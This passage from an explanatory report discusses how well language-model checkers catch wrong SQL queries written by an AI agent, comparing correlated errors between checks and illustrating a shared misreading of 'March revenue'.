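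Even a different kind of checker may not help. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) finds that language models repeated nearly all the confident errors of a model built for making decisions. Some of these shared errors may come from unstated conventions in the human ratings, in which case the models lacked information rather than skill.

These studies had models judge text. A query verifier can also run the query, and Alrashed and colleagues' results suggest that running it makes a difference. All three of their checks use the same model. The table compares the share of wrong queries that passed each pair of checks with the share expected if the two checks failed independently.

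| Pair of checks | Expected to pass both if independent | Passed both |
|---|---|---|
| Direct critique and translation | 51% | 60% |
| Direct critique and invented data | 46% | 46% |
| Translation and invented data | 39% | 40% |

The two checks in which the model only reads the SQL make many of the same mistakes, while the check that runs the query fails almost independently of either. Liang and colleagues found a smaller benefit from varying the method with one model. On 300 failed searches, three different audits produced 95 fully successful diagnoses and repairs, compared with 82 for three copies of the same audit.

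These comparisons show whether checks share mistakes with each other, but they don't test whether the checks share mistakes with the agent. Claude 3.5 Sonnet was worse at judging its own queries than a benchmark's, but the comparison was not controlled. A better experiment would give one checker equally difficult errors from its own model and from other models. Until someone runs it, using a different model to check the agent's queries is a sensible precaution. The gains that Richardson and Venkat and Anjali found from combining models support this.

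Running the query on test data does not catch a misreading of the question that the checker shares with the agent. Suppose the owner asks for March revenue, and both the agent and the checker assume that cancelled orders count. The checker tests the query on a made-up completed order for 40 and a cancelled one for 15, expects 55, gets 55 and accepts the query. A second model might make the same assumption, since nothing in the question rules it out. Checking the shop's written definition of revenue or asking the accountant would expose the mistake.
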